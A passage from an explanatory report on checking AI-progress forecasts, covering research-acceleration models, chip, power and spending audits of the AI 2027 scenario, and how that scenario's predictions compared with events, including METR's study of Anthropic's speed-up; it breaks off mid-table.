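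$$\frac{2(g_T + g_A) - g_T}{g_A} = 2 + \frac{g_T}{g_A}.$$

This factor is 3 if hardware and software contributed equally, and 2.5 if software contributed twice as much as hardware. Cotra likewise considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 because of uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

Improving software takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas formula that weights the two equally, so if experiments stay fixed, output rises only with the square root of labour. Speeding up output by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore requires speeding up labour by a factor of 4 to 9.

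The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and Anthropic's human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to provide an ever larger boost to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the speed-up must be around tenfold, though the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. A tenfold speed-up means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way.

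Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the calculation could match many other reports under different assumptions. For example, if overall progress were 1.5 times as fast instead of twice as fast, and hardware and software had contributed equally, software growth would have to double instead of triple, and the labour speed-up before the final step would be 4 times instead of 9.

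If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power were 0.5 with equal weights, no amount of extra labour could more than double research output, and a threefold rise in software growth would be impossible. So if AI did double Anthropic's pace by speeding up its researchers, computing power for experiments can't yet be that strict a limit. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

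Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding, but a tenfold speed-up doesn't establish that it will. Replacing the fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate with a tenfold one gives a gain of 14% per ECI point, just under the 15% needed. If labour accounts for only half of research effort, as Cotra assumes, the figure falls to 7%, and it falls further if the newest models are more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures are also averages, so someone would have to measure how much the most recent points added to show that the loop sustains itself.

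### Modelling the inputs separately

The AI Futures Model, which AI Futures Project released in December 2025, replaces a single curve with separate inputs and a feedback loop between them:

1. Human programmers and AI agents together supply the labour for coding.
2. This labour combines with computing power to carry out experiments, and research taste determines how much value each one produces.
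3. The results raise software efficiency, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.
4. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how much of the coding AI can do and how good its research taste is.

The forecasters enter their own projections of the leading company's chips and staff, so growth in either can slow. Such a slowdown bends the curve downwards, while AI's growing contribution to research bends it upwards. A plain extrapolation leaves out both effects, which is reasonable only if they cancel out.

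Labour and computing power are slight complements in the model, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. Faster coding therefore helps less and less as the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Better research taste isn't limited in the same way because it gets more out of each experiment, so the model's fastest scenarios usually depend on it. Once AI does all the research, progress depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

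In the new model's median case, ideas get harder to find faster than research taste improves. If only taste improved, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. In the older takeoff model for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. Doublings still got shorter in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as quickly as in the older model. Growth in computing power can also keep progress going when better taste alone would not.

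The first version of the simulation treated a better algorithm as useful immediately, although a company has to train a model with it before that model can contribute to research. In August 2026 the forecasters added the leading company's training runs to the simulation, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The correction matters most when progress is fastest. A three-month wait for a new model is a minor inconvenience if software efficiency doubles every year, but a severe limit if researchers could otherwise double it every month.

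The model still has no separate input for data and implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. In December 2025, Lifland guessed that modelling data properly would make the dates somewhat later, at least if synthetic data turned out to be a poor substitute. Mainly because of this and the chance of undiscovered mistakes, he moved his median for an automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032.

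Other omitted factors could make progress faster. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will design or manufacture better chips, or automate the wider economy. It also leaves out the possibility that a company with vast amounts of AI labour will switch to research that needs fewer experiments, which would ease the bottleneck that the model describes. Lifland cited these factors mainly as reasons to expect faster progress after coding is automated, and he made his forecast for that period faster than the model's.

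### Eight parameters or 33?

The AI Futures Model has 33 adjustable parameters. Its creators are open about the fact that data supports only some of them and that the rest are intuitive guesses. In February 2026 Kwa built a simpler alternative for METR with eight:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}.$$

$S$ is software efficiency, $L$ is human labour and $C$ is computing power. As in Kwa's uplift formula, $f$ is the fraction of tasks that AI can do, so effective labour is $L/(1-f)$. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set the returns to labour and computing power, and $\beta$ again measures how quickly ideas get harder. $f$ follows a logistic curve as effective compute ($C$ times $S$) increases. Kwa assumed that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

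Growth in Kwa's inputs also slows after 2029. Human labour doubles every year until then and grows by 10% a year afterwards, while growth in computing power falls from 2.6-fold a year.

If AI's share of the tasks rises from 50% to 95%, effective labour increases tenfold. With $\alpha$ at 0.2 and $\zeta$ at 0.7, both within Kwa's ranges, that raises research output only 1.6-fold, while one year's growth in computing power nearly doubles it. With Cotra's equal weights, the same increase in labour would roughly triple research output. Kwa gave labour between 12% and 35% of the combined weight. Even if $\alpha$ were 0.35, the highest value Kwa allowed, the second step of Cotra's calculation would require a speed-up of 7 to 23 times instead of 4 to 9.

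Kwa's simpler model leaves out two features that can make the AI Futures Model's dates much earlier: superexponential growth in time horizons and a separate role for research taste. Kwa found that changing only the parameter that controls superexponential growth could move the automated coder's arrival in the AI Futures Model from 2028 to 2049. In the simpler model, the dates depend most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. The weight given to labour relative to computing power hardly affects them, because both are growing quickly.

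Kwa's simpler model gave a median of mid-2032 for 99% automation, and Kwa concluded that the results of the larger AI Futures Model are fairly robust to simplification. This is only mildly reassuring, because Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and took many of the parameter ranges from existing forecasts, so the two models could easily share the same mistakes. Kwa also wrote the simpler model in about 15 hours and put little weight on its exact dates.

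A plain exponential has only a starting value and a slope, but anyone who extends it assumes that chips, staff and data will keep growing as before, or that AI's help will make up the difference. Modelling these inputs explicitly lets other people dispute the assumptions one at a time. For example, someone who expects chip purchases to slow can change that projection and see how far the forecast date moves, which they can't do with a plain exponential.

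But the forecaster also gets many more ways to reach a preferred date. With 33 parameters, several small, reasonable changes can together move the date by years, and a few dozen time-horizon measurements aren't enough to tell which combination is right. The usual protection against overfitting is a backcast, which runs the model over past years to see whether it reproduces them. Kwa thought this probably wasn't feasible because the feedback loop, the model's most important part, had barely begun before 2025.

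Outsiders can estimate how many chips an AI company buys and how many people it employs. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their computing power between experiments, final training and running AI researchers. No one yet has a comparable measurement of the elasticity of substitution or of an AI's research taste. A forecaster can vary those two inputs first and report the resulting range of dates alongside the date from the plain extrapolation.

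## How can a scenario be checked against chips, power and money?

An audit compares the chips, power and money that a scenario needs with what suppliers and lenders can deliver by the dates in the story:

1. List the scenario's stocks, such as installed chips and connected power, and its flows, such as chips made or money spent in a year.
2. Find the latest real figure for each and work out the growth the story needs. To get from $Q_0$ to $Q_1$ in $n$ years, a quantity has to multiply by $(Q_1/Q_0)^{1/n}$ every year.
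3. Compare that with recent growth and with what suppliers could produce if they turned other customers away.
4. Subtract the lead time. If a data centre takes two years to build, one that opens in December 2027 has to be under construction by December 2025.
5. Name the limit that the story reaches first, and when.

### The chips in AI 2027

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) sets out how much computing power the events of *AI 2027* would need and whether chipmakers could supply it. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing power. For example, Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Sales*).

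Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Each year, better designs would get 1.35 times as much computing power from each unit of chip area, and factories would make 1.65 times as much area. Together, these multiply to growth of about 2.2 times a year. The leading company would have 15 to 20 million H100e, drawing about 10 gigawatts (GW).

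| | Latest estimate | Dean's figure for 2027 | Yearly growth needed | Recent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips worldwide | 20 million H100e sold by end of 2025 | 100 million H100e | 2.2x | 3x |
| Leading company's chips | 1.7 million H100e, end of 2025 | 15 to 20 million H100e | 2.9x to 3.4x | 4x |
| Leading company's power | 1.9 GW, end of 2025 | 10 GW | 2.3x | 3x |
| Leading company's spending on computing | $50 billion in 2026 | $100 billion | 2x | 3x |
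| World spending on AI data centres | Approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 | $1 trillion | None | About 1.7x |

The company figures are for OpenAI, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. The world figures come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). *AI 2027* passes on every row, and each of its figures implies slower growth than the industry has recently achieved.

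The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so companies bought about 13 million H100e that year. To reach 100 million, they have to buy 80 million more in two years, which would happen if sales doubled each year (27 million, then 53 million). Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown faster than that, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the total sold would pass 100 million before the end of 2027, even without the last three months' chips, which may not be installed yet.

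This result is fairly safe because data centers take time to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and Epoch's researchers track them using satellite images and permits. By December 2026, much of what will be running at the end of 2027 is therefore already visible in satellite images.

### From chips to a training run

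A company can own the chips in a scenario and still not do what the scenario describes. The computation in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is

$$C = N \cdot F \cdot u \cdot T,$$

where $N$ is the number of H100e working on it, $F$ is the $10^{15}$ operations a second that each can do at most, $u$ is the fraction of that peak they reach in practice and $T$ is the time in seconds. For Agent-1, the AI that the fictional OpenBrain finishes training in February 2026, Dean assumed a world stock of 18 million H100e. The company had 9% of it and put 40% of its share into the run, which makes about 650,000 H100e. If they reach 30% of their peak for eight months, the result is $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

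According to Epoch AI, the largest known real training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$, an eighth as much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that growth in computing power mostly kept pace with the scenario in 2025, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Their best guess was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies no longer disclose this. Companies also need their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its chips about evenly between research and serving users in 2025.

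### Power

Power is a tighter constraint than it appears from the table. Dean expected the power needs of the world's AI data centres to grow by 47 GW, from 15 GW at the end of 2025 to 62 GW at the end of 2027.

All the world's data centres together used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 55 GW, most of it for ordinary computing. In November 2026 the IEA's *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026) projected 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, or an average of 114 GW. AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase, which comes to roughly 44 GW. So *AI 2027* needs in two years about as much new power for AI as the IEA expects in five. (Dean's figure is capacity and the IEA's is average use, which is somewhat lower, but that doesn't close the gap.)

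If the IEA is right, *AI 2027* fails this part of the audit, but only by seven or eight months. Spread evenly, the IEA's increase adds about 18 GW of average use by the end of 2027. If data centres run at 80% of capacity, that means 22 GW of new capacity, for a total of 37 GW. At Dean's efficiency, this would support about 60 million H100e instead of 100 million. Dean's curve passes 60 million in about May 2027. The delay would get longer in later years, because the scenario's demand grows exponentially and the IEA's supply doesn't.

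But the IEA's projection doesn't fit the sales of chips. If chip sales keep multiplying by 2.5 each year and the chips' energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1.26, the trend Dean used, the power needed for new chips doubles every year. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that data centres' power requirements have been growing about that fast. AI was already using tens of gigawatts by mid-2026, comparable to the peak demand of New York state. On that trend, AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 GW by 2030, when the IEA expects 114 GW for all the world's data centres combined.

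Either chip sales slow down or the IEA's projection is too low, as its solar forecasts were. Even the historical figures are uncertain. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* finds that the IEA's estimates of past energy use differ from S&P Global's.

Electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that needs one kilowatt uses about $880 of electricity a year, while Dean put the total cost of owning one H100e at $25,000 in 2025. A company that has paid for the chip would rather pay double for electricity than leave it idle. Getting the power to the site in time is harder than paying for it. The IEA lists delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment among the limits on growth, and planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the grids there can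 now support. Many companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. Ostrovsky reports that xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days this way. Data centres could also free up grid capacity by using less power at peak times. If they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, all of it at those times, the American grid could supply another 76 GW, but operators haven't yet solved the technical problems.

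### Packaging and memory

Dean expected two other constraints to limit chip production before power did. AI chips need advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory through very dense wiring, and high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. Dean thought these would hold growth in chip area to 1.65 times a year through 2027, and that a shortage of silicon wafers would then slow it to about 1.25 times a year.

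The order of bottlenecks has been right so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies packaging as the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. That rise could reflect higher prices or more memory in each chip, so it doesn't prove there is a shortage, but the IEA still lists both memory and packaging as constraints.

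These two limits matter most because AI chip designers have little room to increase their share of either supply. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production. They can therefore get more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but almost all further growth in packaging and memory has to come from new factories. Even without new processor factories, raising their share of processor production from 12% to 100% would allow a little over eightfold growth, enough for about four years at Dean's rate of 1.65 times a year.

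### Four limits in 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* did a longer audit of the same kind. The computation in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phones or solar panels had ever spread, and the study asked which limit would stop it. These were its central estimates of the largest run possible in 2030, each with a wide range around it:

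| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) | Extra time after the power limit, at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power | $2 \times 10^{29}$ | None |
| Chip manufacturing | $9 \times 10^{29}$ | 13 months |
| Data | $2 \times 10^{30}$ | 20 months |
| Latency | $3 \times 10^{31}$ | 43 months |

The latency limit exists because training steps have to happen in order. Each step takes a minimum time, and bigger models need more steps, so beyond some size a run can't finish in a reasonable time however many chips a company has.

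The study concluded that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder compared the increase over GPT-4 to the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4, about a factor of 10,000. If training compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4's $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in mid-2025, it will reach $2 \times 10^{29}$ in late 2029.

The last column is my reason for not relying on any one limit being lifted.

 

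Unlimited power would allow only 13 more months of growth before chip production became the limit, because a 4.5-fold increase takes about a year at this exponential rate.

Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, again found that growth in computing, investment, data, hardware and energy could continue to 2030. It said a slowdown would most likely come from a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, or shortages of chips or energy.

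### Who pays?

Spending on AI data centres is running about a year ahead of Dean's forecast of $600 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion for 2027. The forecast assumed that the cost of an H100e would fall from $20,000 in 2026 to $15,000 in 2027. If it didn't fall, the 60 million H100e due in 2027 would cost $1.2 trillion. This is a real risk, since Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026.

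Large technology companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings or borrow. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI nevertheless found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

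The harder limit comes when the leading AI companies can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In Epoch AI's example, two companies together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total does. For the total to quadruple every year, spending would have to more than double annually, even with cheaper chips. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 and $32 trillion in 2032, about as much as the world now invests in everything.

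Revenue reaches a limit sooner. Anthropic's annual rate was approaching $45 billion by May 2026, Epoch AI reports. Take $50 billion as a starting point in late 2026 and sixfold yearly growth, the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues expected when they used revenue to date the automated coder. After four years,

$$\$50 \text{ billion} \times 6^4 \approx \$65 \text{ trillion},$$

which is more than half of today's world output of about $120 trillion. The increase in the fourth year alone would be $54 trillion. The table shows how long different growth rates can last before one company's revenue reaches a given share of today's output.

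| Yearly growth in revenue | Years to 1% of world output | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 6x | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 3x | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 2x | 4.6 | 7.9 |

So sixfold growth has to slow by about the end of 2029 unless AI takes over a large part of the world's paid work or makes the economy much bigger. A scenario that claims either of these has to include the consequences, such as who loses the wages or what the extra output consists of. *AI 2027* doesn't need such extreme numbers, since Dean projected that the leading company's revenue would rise from $45 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2027.

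### Letting the economy respond

A spreadsheet audit treats world output as fixed, although the point of many scenarios is that AI will increase it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, includes this increase as a feedback loop. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and more cheaply. Output rises, and part of it pays for more chips. The model also treats rapid construction as expensive and allows for limits on energy and the heat that computers give off.

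A reader can check whether a scenario's spending and growth are consistent with each other. Spending $8 trillion on data centres in 2030 might be impossible in today's economy but affordable in one where AI already does a fifth of the work.

However, an imaginary planner makes the investment decisions in *GATE*, so they don't forecast what companies will spend. The planner wants to maximise everyone's consumption over time and, in the basic version, knows exactly what AI will be able to do. Real lenders don't know this and lose their money if they're wrong. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which should reduce investment, according to the paper. The model's stated limitations include leaving out data, treating algorithmic progress as a single number and assuming a fixed list of tasks that AI automates by a simple rule. Most importantly, the user has to enter how much effective compute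 full automation requires. Cotra faced the same threshold problem with biological anchors, and adding an economy to the model doesn't solve it.

### What interest rates imply

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed checking AI forecasts against the bond market. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. If investors expected either, lenders would demand higher interest rates. In a standard model, the interest rate after inflation is

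$$r = \rho + \theta g + p.$$

Here $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, $\theta$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and $p$ is the yearly risk of extinction. With $\rho$ at 1%, $\theta$ at 1 and $p$ at 0, 2% growth gives an interest rate of 3% and 30% growth gives 31%. In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term rates were far too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI within about 30 years.

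The test is much better at ruling out certainty than at ruling out a substantial chance. Suppose that investors are sure of five more ordinary years followed by 25 years of 30% growth. A 30-year bond should then pay about 26% a year. But if they give this future a probability $q$ and otherwise expect 2% growth, the bond's price is almost entirely its value in the ordinary future, multiplied by $1-q$, because its payout is worth next to nothing to people who have become enormously rich. The yearly rate then rises by only about

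$$\frac{-\ln(1-q)}{30}.$$

This is 0.35 percentage points for a 10% chance and 2.3 for a 50% chance. Government borrowing or a change in saving habits could easily hide the smaller figure.

Another objection is that investors may not have thought seriously about AI, and those who have may control too little money to move a market worth trillions. Rates could also stay low during a boom if the gains go mainly to a few owners who save most of their income, or if workers who fear for their jobs save more. The test therefore gives some evidence of what investors expect, but a scenario that contradicts them could still be right.

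### Factories that build factories

Some scenarios continue past software into an industrial boom in which robots build factories that make more robots. The quantity to audit is the doubling time. Let $K$ be the stock of factories and robots, $v$ the time a factory needs to produce everything that goes into another one, and $\tau$ the time it takes to put the new one together and get it running. What opens today depends on the stock that existed when construction began:

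$$\frac{dK}{dt} = \frac{K(t-\tau)}{v}.$$

For steady exponential growth at rate $g$, this becomes

$$g = \frac{e^{-g\tau}}{v},$$

and the doubling time is $\ln 2/g$. The table gives it in months, on the generous assumptions that nothing wears out and that all output goes into expansion.

| Time to produce the inputs for a copy | Construction takes 1 year | Construction takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
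| 2 years | 24 | 19 |
| 1 year | 15 | 10 |
| 6 months | 10 | 6 |
| 1 month | 4.5 | 2 |

If construction takes a year, making a factory twelve times as productive, so that it produces enough for another factory like it in one month instead of one year, shortens the doubling time only from 15 months to 4.5. A scenario with very fast industrial growth therefore has to explain how robots would pour concrete, install machines and fix faults so quickly, as well as how good AI's designs would be.

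A scenario in which the number of robots grows from a million to a billion in two years needs ten doublings of about ten weeks each, which is close to the fastest rate in the table. At their peak, mobile phones doubled in about 12 months, solar capacity in about 20 and genome sequencing in about 7, going by the growth rates in Epoch AI's 2024 study. A young industry can briefly grow faster by taking over other industries' suppliers, as AI chip designers did with packaging and memory. In a single quarter of 2026, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the Google chips it shipped, partly by switching to a more powerful chip, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Such a jump is weak evidence of how fast a whole economy could grow, since an economy has no outside suppliers to take over.

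Chip efficiency is still far from its physical limits. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. An H100 uses about $10^{-12}$ joules per operation. If each operation erases around a thousand bits, conventional chips could become some 350,000 times more efficient before they reached the limit. That would take 55 years if efficiency improved by a factor of 1.26 each year.

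Waste heat could become a limit earlier. If data centres' average power use doubled every year from 55 GW in 2025, it would equal 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs by about 2040. That much heat would warm the planet about as strongly as the greenhouse gases people have added so far. If power use doubled every ten weeks instead, it would reach that level in less than three years. These limits apply to a scenario in which explosive growth continues on Earth for decades, but they don't affect one set in 2027.

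### Progress that needs no new chips

The research speedup in *AI 2027* during 2027 comes almost entirely from software, so an audit of chips, power and money can't confirm it or rule it out. AI goes from making research 4 times as fast to making it 2,000 times as fast, while the leading company's average computing power only about doubles, from 7 million H100e in the first quarter to 15 million in the last. Whether the speedup is plausible depends on how far research labour can make up for scarce computing power, the dispute over substitution described in the previous section.

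More ordinary gains in efficiency also raise the limits. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A check that counted only chips would have underestimated how many agents could run by almost half. Even if spending stopped growing, companies would keep adding chips for years and could keep training new models on the chips they already had.

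Passing the audit is weak evidence that a scenario will happen, because many scenarios that don't happen would pass too. Suppose a reader gives a scenario a 30% chance, and 95% of scenarios that come true would pass, as would 80% of those that don't. A pass raises the chance only to 34%, while a failure lowers it to 10%.

Slow scenarios need the same check. A writer who has a chip shortage stall AI progress in 2027 needs to explain what would stop chip sales, which have been growing 2.5-fold a year, when many of the data centres for those chips are already under construction. A stall around 2030 is easier to defend on these grounds, since that is roughly when power, chip production and spending would all have to grow faster than today's economy could support.

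## How have recent AI scenarios compared with events?

*AI 2027* gives dates for its predictions, and enough of those dates have passed to check it against events. In February 2026, two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, compared the story's 2025 chapters with what happened. They expressed the result as a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the story, so a multiplier of 0.5 means that real progress is half as fast as in the story.

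### How the authors grade their story

The simplest way to get a pace multiplier is to compare two waiting times. If the story reaches some level $s$ months after publication and the world takes $r$ months, then

$$m = \frac{s}{r}.$$

Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so on this measure events moved at about a third of the scenario's pace.

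Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a multiplier for each quantitative prediction, grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories. This gave 58% to 66%, which they summarized as roughly 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They trust those figures less, and this method does give more weight to categories with many similar predictions. But the choice of average changes the grade about as much as the next six months of events did. In July they revised the grade to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%.

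The individual grades vary widely around the average. The largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AIs fix real problems in open-source software. The story has the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Forecasters in a survey also overestimated progress on this test. They expected a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual best was 81%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly higher than in the story, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

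The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical April 2025 model run that matches the story's dates. A strict grader would instead use the curve on the published graph, because that is the one readers saw. That curve contained the bug described earlier, and the actual horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast.

AI's speed-up of software research was also behind the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of the speed-up for early 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was close to what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. The speed-up was behind because it had started from a lower level than they thought, rather than because it had grown too slowly.

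Most of the predictions without numbers held up. In the mid-2025 chapter, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that few people use, while specialised agents begin to change programming. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July with an animation showing it booking a trip, and few people adopted it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September, and Kokotajlo and colleagues report that the rate was above $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release. These predictions were fairly easy, since OpenAI already had an agent, Operator, when the scenario came out. The scenario also has programmers giving agents instructions through Slack and Teams, but Lifland and Kokotajlo did not see an especially large amount of that.

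Political predictions are harder to grade with a ratio. In the story's mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government starts to pull the country's AI research into one national project. A government either makes such a decision or doesn't, so it can't be graded as happening at 65% speed. If it doesn't happen, the later chapters lose part of their basis, because the race with China pushes the American company to take risks. Public attention is also hard to forecast. Respondents to the same survey overestimated AI's prominence with the public, although they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

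### Can one number rescale the story?

Dividing the story's waiting times by the multiplier gives new dates. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the story's speed, those 23 months become about 35, and the date moves to March 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo rescaled all of the story's 2027, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, and got a range of late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. With the August grade of 70% to 90%, simple rescaling puts the superhuman coder between May 2027 and around the start of 2028.

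This works only if the ratio stays the same while the story accelerates, and there is little reason to expect that. Suppose the story follows Lifland and Jurkovic's superexponential curve and the world follows their exponential, both starting with a doubling time of 4.5 months.

| Months since the start | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.84 |
| 42 | 0.67 |
| 73 | 0.50 |

In this example, the world's doubling time stays constant, yet the multiplier halves. Someone who graded the scenario after eight months and rescaled it would expect a ten-year horizon after about 38 months, but the exponential takes 73 months to get there.

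The opposite error is also possible. If the world follows the scenario's curve exactly but three months late, the multiplier after $r$ months is $(r-3)/r$. That gives 67% after nine months, at the end of 2025, and 81% after 16 months, in August 2026, which nearly match the actual grades of 65% and about 80%. The grade may therefore have risen only because a fixed delay is a smaller share of a longer period. In that case, the superhuman coder would arrive in June 2027, nine months earlier than the February grade implies. The lower starting point for AI's speed-up of research fits this reading, though a real acceleration would also raise the grade.

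### From 2028 to 2032 and back to 2027

The authors' own forecasts moved away from the story's date during 2025 and returned to it during 2026.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
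| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The table understates both shifts in the forecasts because the milestones change. AGI is much harder to achieve than an automated coder, and a superhuman AI researcher is also harder. At publication, Kokotajlo expected AGI in 2028, but nine months later he didn't expect even coding to be automated until late 2029. In August, he gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his forecast moved about a year earlier in less than three months. Lifland had not expected even an automated coder before 2030, so his forecast moved by at least two years.

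Lifland had been very uncertain, however. His 80% interval in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Brendan Halstead, their co-author, had a median of January 2029 and an interval that reached 2050. The newer dates are unlikely under those forecasts but not ruled out, which a reader who remembers only the medians would miss.

The later forecasts are also conditional. In August the forecasters clarified that their dates assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and in November they assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". For example, if a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance in 2027 on that condition, and thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance of the milestone in 2027 is 40%. The condition also makes the forecasts harder to grade, because if 2027 passes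 without the milestone, people will have to decide whether any deliberate slowdown was "substantial".

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The biggest reason for the November change was a METR investigation into whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR staff worked on it between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

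METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it neither asked for nor received the chance to try them. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

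On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", which a program or another model can mark. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on the team agreed with the central estimate.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that mattered most to the conclusions. METR could describe what was missing, which included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic explained that this information could help other developers go faster. Even people who saw the missing evidence could interpret much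 of it in several ways. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

### What the public numbers support

The main evidence outsiders can examine is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
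|---|---|
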